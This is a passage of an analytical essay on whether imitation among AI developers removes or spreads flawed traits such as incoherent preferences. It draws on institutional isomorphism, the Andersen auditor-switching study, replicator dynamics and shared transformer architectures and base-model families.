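This difference affects selection for coherence even when nobody copies anything. If customers distrust unfamiliar behavior, each of the five systems with coherence scores from 1 to 5 might lose 0.1 in fitness for every point its score differs from the usual 3. Unusually coherent systems would then lose as much as unusually incoherent ones, so the market would select only for being typical. After one round, the average would still be 3, and the variance would have fallen from 2 to about 1.9.

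### How good the evidence for mimicry is

Researchers have often inferred mimicry simply because organizations do the same thing. The sociologists Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein reviewed 26 studies that tested DiMaggio and Powell's ideas and concluded in 1999 that researchers overused mimicry as an explanation. Coercion or shared professional norms could often have explained the same behavior. Mizruchi and Fein suspected that American academics preferred explanations that did not involve power.

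Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021) point out in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism* that organizations may act alike because the same outside event affects them all. Their example is a 2006 study of companies that dropped the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the scandal over its client Enron. The study found that companies were more likely to leave when others had left, and interpreted this as imitation. But Andersen was collapsing, so its clients had to leave whether or not they paid attention to each other.

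Barnett and colleagues used the same collapse for a better test by tracking where the clients went. Enron announced a huge loss in October 2001, prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, and Andersen's audit work ended that August, so its clients had to choose a new auditor at a time they had not picked. If companies imitate their rivals, Andersen's former clients should have moved to their rivals' auditors. The theory of competitive exclusion predicts the opposite, because it holds that organizations that need the same resources drive each other away or avoid each other. Auditors learn about a client's major customers, research and investment plans, so a company might fear that a shared auditor would leak its secrets to a rival.

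The sample consisted of 527 former Andersen clients that moved to one of the four remaining big accounting firms. Barnett and colleagues ranked the companies in each industry by assets and counted the three just above and the three just below each client as its rivals. They then estimated how much a client's odds of choosing an auditor changed if that auditor already served a rival, after allowing for the auditor's share of the industry. In a second analysis, of 3,073 companies, they tested whether companies were more likely to change auditors in 2003 if their auditor had taken on a rival from Andersen. About 5 percent of all the companies changed auditors that year.

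| What the auditor did | Effect on a company's odds | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Already served any rival | 2.7% lower odds of choosing it | Not significant |
| Already served a larger rival | 7.6% lower odds of choosing it | Not significant |
| Already served a smaller rival | 17.5% lower odds of choosing it | 10% level |
| Accepted any rival from Andersen | 62% higher odds of leaving it | 5% level |
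| Accepted a smaller rival from Andersen | 43% higher odds of leaving it | Not significant |
| Accepted a larger rival from Andersen | 61% higher odds of leaving it | 10% level |

Barnett and colleagues conclude that companies' choices of auditor showed competitive exclusion and no mimetic isomorphism. Large companies avoided the auditors of smaller rivals because those rivals had more to gain from leaks, and small companies tended to leave an auditor when a larger rival hired it.

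The evidence for exclusion is modest, since two of the three significant results reach only the 10 percent level. The evidence against imitation is weaker still. For rivals of any size, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 percent lower odds to 21 percent higher odds, so some imitation could have gone undetected. Companies also preferred auditors that already dominated their industry. A market share ten percentage points higher raised an auditor's odds of being chosen by roughly 10 percent. Barnett and colleagues treat market share as a measure of expertise, which is reasonable, but a company that wanted to follow its industry's usual practice would have made the same choice. The sample also leaves out 46 clients that moved to smaller accounting firms. More than nine in ten of the clients that otherwise qualified stayed with a big, respectable auditor, and the study was not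 designed to test whether they did so for quality or for legitimacy.

The study shows that companies may avoid sharing something with a rival even when they are under pressure to decide quickly, but it does not refute DiMaggio and Powell. AI developers may be similarly wary of sharing a supplier that could leak their plans. They have less reason to avoid a published method, because using it reveals nothing to the rival who published it.

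Beckert makes a broader criticism in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), arguing that the pressures that make organizations alike can also keep them different or drive them apart. Powerful states have imposed their own institutions on defeated enemies, but colonial powers deliberately gave their colonies institutions unlike those at home. Uncertain lawmakers may copy a foreign policy that looks successful or reject it as alien, as German lawmakers did when they opposed a British-style estate tax in the early twentieth century.

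Competition, too, can make companies more similar or more different. Beckert expects it to make them similar when they sell much the same product and compete mainly on cost. When products can differ, companies may look for a niche that no rival occupies. For AI, this suggests that general-purpose assistants will converge more than specialized systems. But systems in different niches need not differ in coherence. Beckert also admits that his conditions are still rather vague.

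He also distinguishes two motives that people often confuse: attraction, where organizations copy a model because they are convinced it is better, and mimesis, where they copy it because they are disoriented and want a defense in case things go wrong. Attraction is more likely to spread things that work, provided the conviction rests on good evidence.

The same dispute exists about states. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, argued in 1979 that states, even those with revolutionary ideologies, copy the military practices of successful competitors because those that fall behind are in danger. Other scholars think that armies also copy to look modern and legitimate, and that officers learn from foreign colleagues what a proper army should be like. If Waltz is right, threatened states should copy most and should concentrate on what wins wars. The search for legitimacy, however,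 could lead even a state without serious enemies to copy a great power's army. States often have both kinds of reasons. Beckert describes how Japan in the late nineteenth century modeled its army, police and civil law on those of several European countries. Foreign powers would recognize Japan as a sovereign state only if it reformed, but Japanese reformers also wanted to industrialize.

### Why AI developers copy each other

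AI developers meet some of DiMaggio and Powell's conditions for mimicry. Their technology is poorly understood, in that developers often know a method works without knowing why. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), the Google engineer Noam Shazeer tested small changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Several improved the results, but Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Google used one of these changes in its PaLM model. Meta then adopted it for its first Llama model, crediting PaLM as the inspiration in its 2023 paper.

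This looks more like attraction than mimesis, because published measurements supported the choice. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text or solves programming problems. DiMaggio and Powell's theory fits better where such measurements are missing. Developers who don't routinely test for coherence may copy a well-tested method for good reasons and still change their model's coherence without knowing it.

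AI developers' goals are only partly ambiguous. Revenue and test scores are clear enough, but "helpful," "safe" and "generally intelligent" can mean many things. A developer who isn't sure how a helpful assistant should behave may well use the market leader's assistant as the standard. There are also few leading models to imitate, which should make the field uniform faster.

Developers' public statements rarely reveal which motive matters most, since executives have little reason to say that they copied a rival because they were unsure what to do. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. That might reflect a careful estimate of what a company loses by falling behind, but it also fits Alchian's remark that managers find it safer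 to fail in the conventional way.

Safety policies are a clearer case of institutional isomorphism. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. The nonprofit evaluator METR, then called ARC Evals, had promoted the idea, rather like the consultants who advised WNET. Imitation, professional contacts and government pressure all probably played a part, but the order of events doesn't show how much each contributed. These policies deal mainly with dangers such as weapons development and cyberattacks. If developers copy each other's lists of tests and no list includes a test for coherence, incoherent preferences can go unnoticed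 throughout the industry.

Similar models can also result from independent discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which worked in a similar way. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. But o1 had already shown that the approach could work, and OpenAI had said that it used reinforcement learning, so the discovery was only partly independent. Knowing that a problem has a solution, and roughly where to look, can save a company a lot of effort even if it has to work out the details itself.

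People also carry methods between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023. Both groups of founders knew from the inside how their former employers worked. DiMaggio and Powell would call this kind of transfer normative isomorphism. It can spread habits that no published paper mentions, such as which problems researchers think are worth testing for.

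Shared suppliers can make models alike without any developer copying another. Many developers train on Nvidia's chips and on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If that text leads models to have inconsistent preferences, many models may acquire the same inconsistencies. Different training data might make the models more varied, but greater secrecy between companies would not.

Developers sometimes avoid sharing a supplier, much as companies avoided sharing an auditor. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplied human-labeled training data to several leading developers. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with it, and that other customers worried about exposing their research plans to Meta. This resembles competitive exclusion, but it need not make the models more different. If the customers switch to companies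 that hire similar workers and give them similar instructions, the data may be much the same.

Researchers could look for copying in details that serve no purpose. Two developers working separately on the same problem will probably both find the features needed to solve it, but they are less likely to make the same arbitrary choices or harmless mistakes. Shared oddities therefore suggest copying, shared staff or shared data. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know when each oddity appeared, who had moved between the companies, and what data each had used. A sudden interruption, such as a supplier closing or a developer no longer publishing its methods, would help for the same reason that Andersen's collapse did. If two companies' models began to diverge after one stopped publishing, imitation had probably kept them similar, whereas a common source would be more likely if they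 stayed just as similar.

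## Whether copying the successful removes bad traits or spreads them

A developer that copies a more successful rival may lose some of its own faults and pick up some of the rival's. Game theorists have mostly studied models in which such imitation makes faults rarer across the population. Management researchers have built models in which harmful practices spread from company to company and persist. These findings are compatible because the models differ in whom the imitators copy and what they know about the outcomes.

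### How imitation removes dominated strategies

In game theory, a strategy is a way of acting, and its payoff is what it earns. A strategy is dominated if some alternative earns more in every circumstance. An incoherent system's strategy can be dominated, since a system that pays for each trade in a money pump ends up with less than an otherwise identical system that refuses the trades.

The standard model of imitation is the replicator equation:

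ẋᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes, fᵢ is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the average payoff in the population. A strategy's share grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below.

Biologists used the replicator equation to describe natural selection, but simple copying produces it too. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) describes a rule in which each individual occasionally looks at one random peer and adopts that peer's strategy with a probability equal to the payoff it observes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Strategy i gains users at the rate xᵢfᵢ, because a share xᵢ of the peers use it and their average payoff is fᵢ. It loses users at the rate xᵢf̄, because its own users also look at random peers, whose average payoff is f̄. The difference between the two rates,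 xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), is the rate of change in the replicator equation. A single observation may be very noisy, but the noise averages out in a large population.

It takes two lines to show what happens to a dominated strategy. Let i be the dominated strategy, j the strategy that beats it, and c the smallest gap between their payoffs:

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (fᵢ − f̄) − (fⱼ − f̄) = fᵢ − fⱼ ≤ −c

xᵢ(t)/xⱼ(t) ≤ [xᵢ(0)/xⱼ(0)] · e^(−ct), which goes to 0

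The average payoff cancels, so the ratio between the two strategies' shares doesn't depend on what everyone else is doing. With payoffs of 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio of the worse strategy's share to the better one's halves about every seven units of time. Even if 99 percent of the population starts with the worse strategy, fewer than 1 percent still use it after about 92 units.

Ethan Akin published an early result of this kind in 1980. John Nachbar (1990) and Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang (1992) established it for a much wider class of imitation processes, in which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster. The survey *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2011) explains that game theorists cared because, if evolution or imitation removes dominated strategies, economists can treat people as roughly rational without assuming that they reason well.

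Imitators don't need to know how much better a strategy is. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov 2019) studies people who look at one random opponent and copy that opponent's strategy if it has just earned more than their own. This can make the population poorer. In one game, an ambitious strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 against a cautious strategy, which always earns 3. When 40 percent of people are ambitious, the ambitious strategy earns more on average than the cautious one, 4 against 3. Its share still falls, because six in ten of its users have just earned nothing and will switch when they observe a cautious player. Dominated strategies do still die out under this rule.

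The proof covers strategies that earn less in every circumstance. A strategy that earns less in some circumstances and the same in all others may survive. Incoherence is often like this, because it reduces earnings only when somebody offers trades that exploit it. Loginov gives an example with strategies A, B and C, in which A earns more than B only when it meets C. But C earns less than either of them and dies out, after which A and B earn the same and coexist. Circular preferences could survive similarly if the traders who exploited them went out of business first.

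### Paying more attention to common or unfamiliar strategies

The results of Nachbar and of Samuelson and Zhang assume that a strategy gets attention in proportion to how many people use it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, split imitation into choosing a strategy to consider and deciding whether to adopt it. In the replicator equation, a strategy that 10 percent of people use gets 10 percent of the attention. Mertikopoulos and Viossat regard this as a legacy of the equation's origins in biology. People who choose whom to imitate may well give common strategies more or less than their share of attention, and in either case a dominated strategy can survive.

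One of their examples is following the majority, where people ask several others what they do and consider only the most common answer. If each person asks three others, a strategy used by 60 percent of the population is the most common answer about 65 percent of the time. If people then adopt it with a probability proportional to its payoff, a strategy with a payoff of 0.9 gains on one with a payoff of 1.0 once more than about 55 percent of people use it, and eventually takes over completely. Another example is confirmation bias, where people keep their strategy if anyone they ask also uses it, so users of a common strategy rarely consider changing.

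Mertikopoulos and Viossat compare the effect of majority-following to a bonus for doing what others do. As an illustration, let one AI design pay 1.0 and another 0.9, and give each a bonus of 0.3 times its share of the market. The bonus might come from tools that work with the popular design or from engineers who know it. If x is the worse design's share, it grows when

0.9 + 0.3x > 1.0 + 0.3(1 − x)

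which means that x must be more than two thirds. Below that level the better design wins, as the replicator equation predicts without a bonus. Once everyone uses the worse design it earns 1.2, so a newcomer with hardly any users would need to pay more than 1.2 to gain ground, although 0.9 would have been enough to match the worse design without the bonus. Strictly speaking, the bonus means that the worse design is no longer dominated, because it really does earn more when it is common. Its users aren't making a mistake, but they would all do better if they could switch together.

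The same effect can protect a good design. If a large enough temporary advantage brought the better design into use everywhere, people would keep using it after the advantage had gone, even if it became slightly worse than its rival. Copying what is common therefore tends to preserve it, so the early history of a market has a large effect on which designs last.

Curiosity about unfamiliar strategies can also help a dominated strategy survive. People who already know how their own strategy performs may prefer to learn about others. In one model by Mertikopoulos and Viossat, people who meet a user of their own strategy try once more to find someone different. If they meet someone with a different strategy, they adopt it with a probability proportional to its payoff. A dominated strategy survives if its payoff is more than half its rival's. It ends up with a fifth of the population if its payoff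 is two thirds of its rival's, and with 42 percent if its payoff is 90 percent of its rival's.

These people consider how well the other strategy pays but don't compare it with their own, so users of the better strategy keep switching to the worse one. With only two strategies, comparing them is enough to eliminate the dominated one, however unevenly people spread their attention. A dominated strategy can survive such comparisons if there are more than two strategies and circumstances keep changing. Mertikopoulos and Viossat simulated a population in which one strategy pays well in some periods and a second pays well in the others, while a third is a copy of the second that always pays slightly less. Whenever the first strategy stops paying well, its users look for something better, and some of them switch to the inferior copy. The copy kept about 20 percent of the population when its payoff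 was 0.05 lower than the original's and about 10 percent when it was 0.1 lower.

Elimination is also less certain when shocks hit every user of a strategy at once. Suppose a strategy's users increase by 60 percent in good years and fall by 50 percent in bad years, and both are equally common. Average growth is 5 percent a year, but after one good year and one bad year only 80 percent of the users are left. A strategy whose numbers stay constant would eventually overtake it. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) models imitation under such shocks and finds that the noise affects the outcome only when some strategies are more volatile than others.

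According to *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026), Mertikopoulos and Viossat showed earlier that dominated strategies can survive when shocks are strong but not when they are weak. If people judge strategies by their total payoffs so far instead of the latest ones, dominated strategies die out however strong the shocks are. A developer who looks at a rival's whole record is therefore less likely to copy a bad design than one who reacts to the latest launch. However, AI models seldom have long records because developers replace them often.

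### Copying winners when success is partly luck

In the replicator equation, people copy random peers, so luck averages out. But companies are more likely to study the market leader, and then luck doesn't average out. If 100 equally good companies differ only by chance, the best result averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A company that copies everything the leader does can still expect only an average result.

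*In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) simulates an industry in which companies that think they are failing copy their most successful peers. Innovations spread in waves even when they were worthless. When a company succeeds by luck, others adopt the innovation it happens to be using. Most of them do no better than before and, disappointed, copy the next successful company, which may be using a different innovation. The cycles were most robust when innovations helped a little, presumably because a small benefit creates more successful users for others to copy but is too small to prevent disappointment.

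The model's managers look only at performance. Strang and Still (2004), in *In search of the Èlite*, checked this assumption against reports from real managers in benchmarking teams, which study other companies for ideas. The real managers looked for solutions to performance problems and relied heavily on success stories, but they also paid close attention to prestigious companies. Strang and Still therefore changed the simulation so that companies copied an elite whose prestige depended only partly on its results. Companies as a group still benefited from copying, but a wider range of innovations became fads.

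Consultants can produce similar waves without deceiving anyone. In the simulations of *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, both companies and consultants copy their most successful peers. A popular innovation attracts low-quality consultants, whose clients get poor results, and the innovation loses its appeal. Meanwhile, the better consultants move to less crowded fields, where the next fashion begins.

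Fads of this kind come and go, so luck alone doesn't explain why a bad practice would last. It may last if people don't see the companies it ruins. Jerker Denrell, a management researcher, showed that people who study only surviving companies can conclude that a risky practice is a good one. Suppose 100 cautious companies earn 5 million dollars each. Another 100 take a gamble in which half earn 12 million each and half lose 4 million each and go bankrupt. The gamblers average only 4 million, so caution is better. But a researcher who studies only the survivors will find 50 gamblers earning 12 million each and 100 cautious companies earning 5 million each.

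Even professionals often make the mistake of studying only successes. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) reported that when Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also studied failures, they replied that they hadn't, "because we're interested in success!" Similarly, AI developers can examine a rival's released models but usually not the ones it abandoned, so they may not learn that the method behind a famous model failed in most other attempts.

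Observing successes over a longer period doesn't always help, because success can lead to more success. An assistant with many users may attract more users because it is well known. Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that under such conditions the highest performers are not the ones with the highest expected skill. An extreme lead mostly indicates that success strongly reinforced itself. Imitators who want to learn from skill would do better to study companies that are doing well but not spectacularly.

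### Harmful practices that last

Denrell's gamblers have a chance of doing very well. Vermeulen (2018), in *A basic theory of inheritance*, asks whether a practice could spread and last even if it shortened the expected life of every company that adopted it. Vermeulen compares such a practice to a virus, which can thrive although it harms its hosts. He argues that this can happen under three conditions:

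- Companies associate the practice with success.
- They can't tell what its long-term effects are, a situation that management researchers call causal ambiguity.
- It spreads to new companies faster than it kills the ones that have it.

A bad practice can become associated with success because it brings short-term benefits, because it worked in another industry, or because a company that was already successful adopted it, as when many companies copied General Electric's quality program, Six Sigma. Copying may also turn a good practice into a bad one. Japanese manufacturers who controlled quality throughout production could often stop inspecting finished goods. A Western imitator who only stopped the inspections would have copied a result of good quality control without adopting the quality control itself.

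Vermeulen's main example is fertility treatment in the United Kingdom, where clinics must publish the percentage of their treatments that lead to a birth. Vermeulen and Mihaela Stan had earlier found that many clinics had begun to turn away patients with difficult conditions. This immediately raised a clinic's ranking and was easy to copy, since a clinic could identify difficult cases from a patient's age, medical history and some standard tests. But doctors who saw only easy cases hardly improved with experience. Clinics that treated more difficult patients started with lower success rates and overtook the others after about 100 cases, roughly a year's work for an average young clinic. The difference took several years to become significant, and even then it was only a few percentage points.

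Fertility treatment succeeds 20 to 30 percent of the time, and success depends on many factors, so clinics could easily miss a small, delayed loss. When clinics that selected patients fell behind, some selected even more strictly. Because the evidence covers success rates rather than closures, it is better evidence of why the practice spread than that it made clinics close sooner.

To show that the three conditions are enough, Vermeulen simulated an industry of 1,000 companies in which one company starts a harmful practice. Companies normally have a 2 percent chance of failing each quarter. The practice halves that risk for two and a half years and then raises it steeply. Vermeulen calculated that a company survives an average of 12.3 years without the practice and only 5 with it. Companies are more likely to adopt the practice if their neighbors have it, and they can drop it if they see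 many adopters fail. Nearly every company had adopted it within seven years. After about ten years the industry stabilized with fewer companies than before, most of which still used the practice.

The simulation shows that this outcome can happen but not that it is common, because Vermeulen chose the rates. The early benefit matters a great deal because it lets the practice spread while its first users look healthier than everyone else. A trait that hurt its carriers from the start would have much more trouble spreading.

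The number of companies that survive depends on how customers choose. If they buy only products that meet a certain standard, widespread use of a bad practice drives companies out of business. If they buy the best product on offer, a company can survive as long as its rivals are equally bad. Vermeulen says the practice then "lowers the bar," and in this version of the simulation many more companies stayed in business while using it.

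Practices may also spread too far without any such confusion. Brahm, Loch and Poblete (2025), in *Overshooting of (Useful) Cultural Practices*, criticize Vermeulen for assuming a practice that is harmful from the start. In their model, a practice is useful at first but becomes less so as more people in an organization adopt it. Each new adopter gains something but reduces the benefit to the others, and nobody considers that loss. People also gain status from the practice, which does nothing for the company's profits. So more people adopt it than is best for the company, even if everyone can see its effects. The paper applies this to methods such as Six Sigma, which worked well in factories but did harm when companies extended them to research and product development.

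Their account suggests that a trait that is good in moderation could make systems less coherent. An assistant that adapts its tone to each user may be more pleasant to talk to. If developers kept increasing this adaptability because adaptable assistants were winning users, they might end up with systems that also adapt their stated preferences, and so contradict themselves from one conversation to the next.

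### When a bad trait comes with a good one

A trait that does nothing for a company can spread because the company has other strengths. Geneticists use the term hitchhiking for a similar process, in which a harmful gene can become common because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

In the simplest case, five of ten companies have a trait that lowers their performance by 0.2 standard deviations, and everything else that affects performance varies independently between companies. If performance is normally distributed, the top company has the trait about 41 percent of the time. If the other nine then copy the leader completely, the trait spreads to the whole industry in those cases and disappears in the rest.

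Copying the leader removes the trait only slightly more than half the time, and the result is hard to reverse because all ten companies are now alike. In a large population, gradual copying of random peers would almost certainly have removed the same trait eventually. When a trait is already common, copying the leader removes it even less often. If nine of the ten companies carry it, the leader carries it about 87 percent of the time.

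A real innovation makes hitchhiking more likely. As a further illustration, suppose that one company invents a training method that improves performance by 1 standard deviation, while a circular preference in its system again costs 0.2. There are four possible combinations:

| Combination | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| New method, no circular preference | +1.0 |
| New method with circular preference | +0.8 |
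| Neither | 0 |
| Circular preference only | −0.2 |

If rivals can copy the company's system only as a whole, the best combination, the method with coherent preferences, doesn't exist at first. Under the replicator equation, everyone then ends up in the second row, and the circular preference becomes universal although it has hurt every system that had it. Copying still made sense for the imitators, because each gained 0.8. A strategy disappears under the equation only if a better one is already in use, so the circular preference stays until somebody creates the best combination. Until then, whether the preference spreads depends mostly on whether the inventor happened to have it.

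A developer who found the missing combination would also gain only 0.2 standard deviations, far less than the method itself brought. Developers who care mainly about performance would probably look first for another method worth 1 standard deviation, and any new method they copied could bring its own hitchhiker.

### What decides the outcome

Copying removes bad traits more reliably when success is measured with less noise. In the example of ten companies with five carriers, imitators could judge each company by its average over 16 independent periods instead of one. Averaging cuts the noise to a quarter, so the same handicap amounts to 0.8 standard deviations, and the top company carries the trait only about 20 percent of the time. But if each period is one model generation, at two generations a year this would take eight years, and the models would have changed in the meantime. Testing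 directly for circular preferences would be much quicker, because a developer wouldn't have to infer the trait from success in the market.

It also helps if imitators can copy a useful trait alone. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen, Yi and Lee, 2019) models companies that each make a series of yes-or-no decisions, grouped into blocks. A block improves performance only if every decision in it is right. If each block contains one decision, a company can see what each change is worth, but in a block of five, a company that gets four decisions right gains nothing until it corrects the fifth. Companies facing large blocks therefore have a reason to copy many decisions at once, even though some may be harmful.

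Posen and colleagues compared two ways of copying. In benchmarking, a company adopts practices that are common among the companies doing better than itself. In the other method, it copies some of the practices of the best company it can observe. When the same practices suit everyone, benchmarking does worse, because a bad practice that is common among the better companies spreads further. Copying the best company largely avoids this, since it doesn't depend on how many others use a practice. When companies serve markets with different needs, benchmarking does better. The best company may then be in another market and its practices may not suit the imitator, whereas benchmarking tends to pick out practices from the imitator's own market.

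A general-purpose AI assistant is closer to the case where the same practices suit everyone, so developers should be wary of features that all leading assistants share. Copying some of the leader's practices works better when the leader changes often. Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, simulated industries in which companies copy the top performer. When companies were closely matched, the lead shifted frequently, so imitators encountered a wider range of practices and could learn different things from successive leaders. In an industry with one dominant company, they would keep copying the same practices.

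The speed of copying matters in relation to the speed of failure. A simplified version of Vermeulen's third condition makes this precise. Let x be the share of companies that carry a harmful trait. While the trait is rare, each carrier passes it on to b others a year. The trait raises a carrier's yearly risk of failure by h, newcomers who replace failed companies resemble the rest of the industry, and a fraction d of carriers drop the trait each year. Then

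ẋ = x[(b − h)(1 − x) − d]

and the share settles at 1 − d/(b − h) if b − h is greater than d. Otherwise the trait dies out. With b = 0.5, h = 0.1 and d = 0.1, three quarters of companies carry the trait in the long run. Slower copying can eliminate it: if b falls to 0.15, the trait dies out, although it does no more harm than before. If nobody ever drops the trait, it spreads to every company whenever b is greater than h.

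The trait can therefore become more common even while its carriers fail faster than everyone else. Among AI developers, copying is probably much faster than failure. A company can adopt a rival's method within months, while well-funded developers can survive several disappointing models. Bankruptcy would then remove very few bad traits, and most would disappear only when developers noticed the fault and dropped it. In the example with b = 0.5, raising d from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the long-run share of carriers from 75 percent to 25 percent.

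How easily a developer can drop a trait depends partly on how deeply the rest of the system relies on it. A developer can rewrite an instruction in a day but may have to retrain a model to change a preference acquired early in training. Vermeulen suggests that some harmful practices also lead companies to blame their problems on something else, so they never look for the real cause.

Developers also need to compare themselves with others that lack the bad trait. In Vermeulen's simulation, companies learn that the practice is harmful by watching neighbors that use it fail while neighbors without it survive. As more companies adopt it, fewer such comparisons remain, and if every company used it, none could learn of the harm this way.

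## Shared architectures and base models

A bad trait can hitchhike on a good one only if developers copy the two together. An architecture contains no preferences, so a developer who reuses one still has to train the model, whereas the weights of a base model already hold what it has learned, including any circular preferences. Most of the evidence on both kinds of copying comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

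### One design in several models

The transformers behind most language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second network then processes the result. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka remarks in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* on how similar recent models still look to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. One important change is the mixture of experts, which replaces the second network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This keeps the computation per token fairly low even in a very large model. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts.

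In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which combines a mixture of experts with latent attention, a way of saving memory by storing a compressed record of earlier tokens. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, reused this design for Kimi K2 in July 2025. The South Korean company SK Telecom published a very similar model, A.X K2, in August 2026. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) give these specifications:

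| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion | 688 billion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion | 33 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Experts to choose from in a layer | 256 | 384 | 256 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads (units that work in parallel) | 128 | 64 | 64 |

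Moonshot adopted DeepSeek-V3's architecture for K2 after trying many alternatives, none of which beat it, according to Shaowei Liu, one of the company's engineers. K2 was already going to be larger than DeepSeek-V3 and use a newer training algorithm, and Moonshot didn't want to add another untested change. Liu wrote that the company shouldn't pick an inferior architecture just to be different.

Moonshot therefore changed only four settings. It added experts because this reduced prediction error in its experiments without adding computation per token. It cut the number of attention heads from 128 to 64 because keeping 128 would have required 83 percent more computation on a text of 128,000 tokens, while doubling the heads had reduced prediction error by only about 1 percent in its tests. The other two changes were to the layers without experts and to how the model groups experts.

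This is what Beckert calls attraction, because Moonshot had good evidence that the design worked. However, that evidence concerned only prediction error and running costs.

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 from scratch as part of a government project, hoping to reduce South Korea's reliance on foreign AI. The model still uses DeepSeek's latent attention and a later DeepSeek method for long texts, and SK Telecom cites Moonshot's findings for its choice of 64 attention heads. The model also has 256 experts, the same number DeepSeek uses, but SK Telecom chose that number to reach a planned total size and because a power of two suits the hardware, so it might have done so without DeepSeek's example.

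Developers also move away from the shared design. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, uses the company's own attention method in 69 of its 93 layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the other 24 used latent attention until November, when K3.1 Pro switched them to DeepSeek's method for long texts. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, combines attention methods from Moonshot and DeepSeek. Because developers can adopt one component at a time, hitchhiking is less likely with architectures than with finished models.

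### What an architecture leaves open

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 share most of their architecture, but Moonshot trained K2 on its own selection of 15.5 trillion tokens. Two developers could train the same architecture on different data and get one model with consistent preferences and another with circular ones.

SK Telecom's A.X K2 suggests that a model's performance depends heavily on its training data. It was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than its predecessor, yet it scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some tests. SK Telecom attributes most of the improvement to better data, but it also changed the architecture, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

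An architecture could still affect coherence. With DeepSeek's method for long texts, an attention layer uses at most 2,048 earlier tokens at each step, or 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text. If the model misses a preference it stated much earlier, it may contradict itself. SK Telecom found that the method made practically no difference to A.X K2's score on a test of long texts (62.80 before and 62.99 after), but that test doesn't check whether preferences stay consistent. A.X K2, K3.1 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5 all use the method, so they would share any such weakness.

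Inherited weights tie models together more closely than a shared architecture does. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used 2,934 models to test whether averaging the scores of a model's parents and other close relatives could predict its own scores on six standard tests. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.52, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions based on a model's architecture, its size and how its developers derived it reached only 0.26. The comparison is a little unfair to architecture, because the two sets of predictions came from different statistical methods.

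Tamura and colleagues conclude that knowledge and complex reasoning stay close to the parent model's level during fine-tuning, while the ability to follow instructions changes a lot. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for the general result. In a test on 18 models from one family, relatives' scores correlated with actual scores at 0.61 for multistep reasoning and 0.18 for following instructions, but across the broader set of models the correlations were 0.38 and 0.37. None of the six tests measures whether preferences are consistent, so coherence might follow either pattern.

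### A few families of base models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, and the models derived from them, on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. In February 2026, 69 percent of new derivatives came from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 11 percent came from Meta's Llama. The leading family has changed quickly. The share derived from the French company Mistral's models peaked at 57 percent in December 2023, and Llama's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024.

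Dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of these shares gives an effective number of families. With shares of 69 and 11 percent, the result is about 2, however the remaining 20 percent is distributed, so drift would be strong. This figure may be too low, because Alibaba trains separate Qwen base models of different sizes, which could differ in coherence even though they probably share much of their data and training methods.

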